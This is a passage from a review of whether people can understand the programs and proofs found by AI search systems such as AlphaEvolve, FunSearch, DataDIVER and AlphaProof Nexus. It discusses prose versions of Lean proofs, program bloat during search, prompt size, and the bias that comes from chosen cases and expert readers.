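The researchers could not find the rule for the chosen option by reading the code alone. They first took it for the familiar gradual update, and only automatic tests that removed parts of the program showed that a complete overwrite worked as well. The programs use standard names such as "learning rate", which make them easier to read but may also lead readers to interpret them conventionally. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the simplified programs for readability without changing what they compute.

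Castro and colleagues said that the programs from their earlier system "can readily be interpreted". Kasenberg and colleagues limit their claim to their simpler programs. But even the simplified programs they could not fully understand usually suggested ideas to test.

### Readable versions of machine proofs

A Lean proof can make a theorem certain and still leave mathematicians wanting to know why it is true. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, Bérczi validated AlphaProof Nexus's solutions and helped write natural-language versions of its proofs. The proof for Erdős problem 125 suggests that writing such versions can be worthwhile, since its main idea, that gaps recur near places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, fits in a few paragraphs.

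Most mathematicians read prose and many do not know Lean, so the need for prose versions does not show that the Lean proofs were unusually obscure. In the Kakeya project, Deep Think wrote a prose proof before AlphaProof formalized it, so people had an explanation from the start. When a system searches directly in Lean, someone has to write the explanation afterwards.

### Program growth and the price of simplicity

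Programs often become more complicated as a search goes on. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) measured this in systems that evolve optimisation algorithms, mainly by counting tokens (the basic symbols of the code). Language models tended to write more complex code with repeated prompting, and the extra complexity sometimes made the algorithms worse.

The problem also occurs outside evolutionary search. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) examined AI agents' successful software fixes that were longer than the human versions. Two language models acting as judges attributed the extra length to needlessly wordy code in about 60% of them.

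FunSearch's preference for shorter programs and DataDIVER's second search both counteract this growth. In all five of DataDIVER's datasets, programs predicted less well the more they were simplified, though DataDIVER could remove most of the complexity with little loss of accuracy. In bin packing, by contrast, a simpler rule performed better.

Giving the language model less information may also help. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve's programs generalised better when it was shown solutions only for small sizes because less information encourages more fundamental ideas. One plausible reason is that a model shown solutions for many sizes can treat each as a special case instead of looking for a pattern.

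This finding concerns the prompt; the evaluator still tested the Kakeya and Nikodym programs on many large primes. Georgiev and colleagues also got better results by working on families of related problems together, so less data is not always better. They report the prompt finding as practical experience from several problems and did not test it with repeated runs like those they used to compare language models. A controlled test would vary only the number of solutions shown and score the programs on sizes kept out of the search. Baek and colleagues, studying a different question, similarly tested search programs on code lengths excluded from the search.

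### Chosen cases and independent readers

Most of these reports come from people who developed the system or worked closely with its developers. The reports show that reading an artifact can lead to a new result, but not how often this happens. Other mathematicians can check the results, including the symmetric admissible sets and Tao's theorem. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's matching constructions "often" came with an interpretable description, but calculating a rate would require counting the artifacts that experts studied without learning anything.

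The readers were also unusually well prepared. Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians, and Kasenberg's team includes specialists in the behaviour their programs describe. A safety auditor reading a program from an unfamiliar field might understand much less of it. Herrmann and Pallez's assessment is more independent, but it covers only a few rules for one problem.

Their definition of interpretability suggests a direct experiment. Researchers could give a program to experts who had no part in making it and ask them to predict its decisions on new inputs. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only examples of the program's decisions. If the first group did no better, the code would not be helping them. DataDIVER's output would suit this experiment because it includes several programs of different complexity for the same data. The results would show how much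 understanding people gain for a given loss in predictive accuracy.
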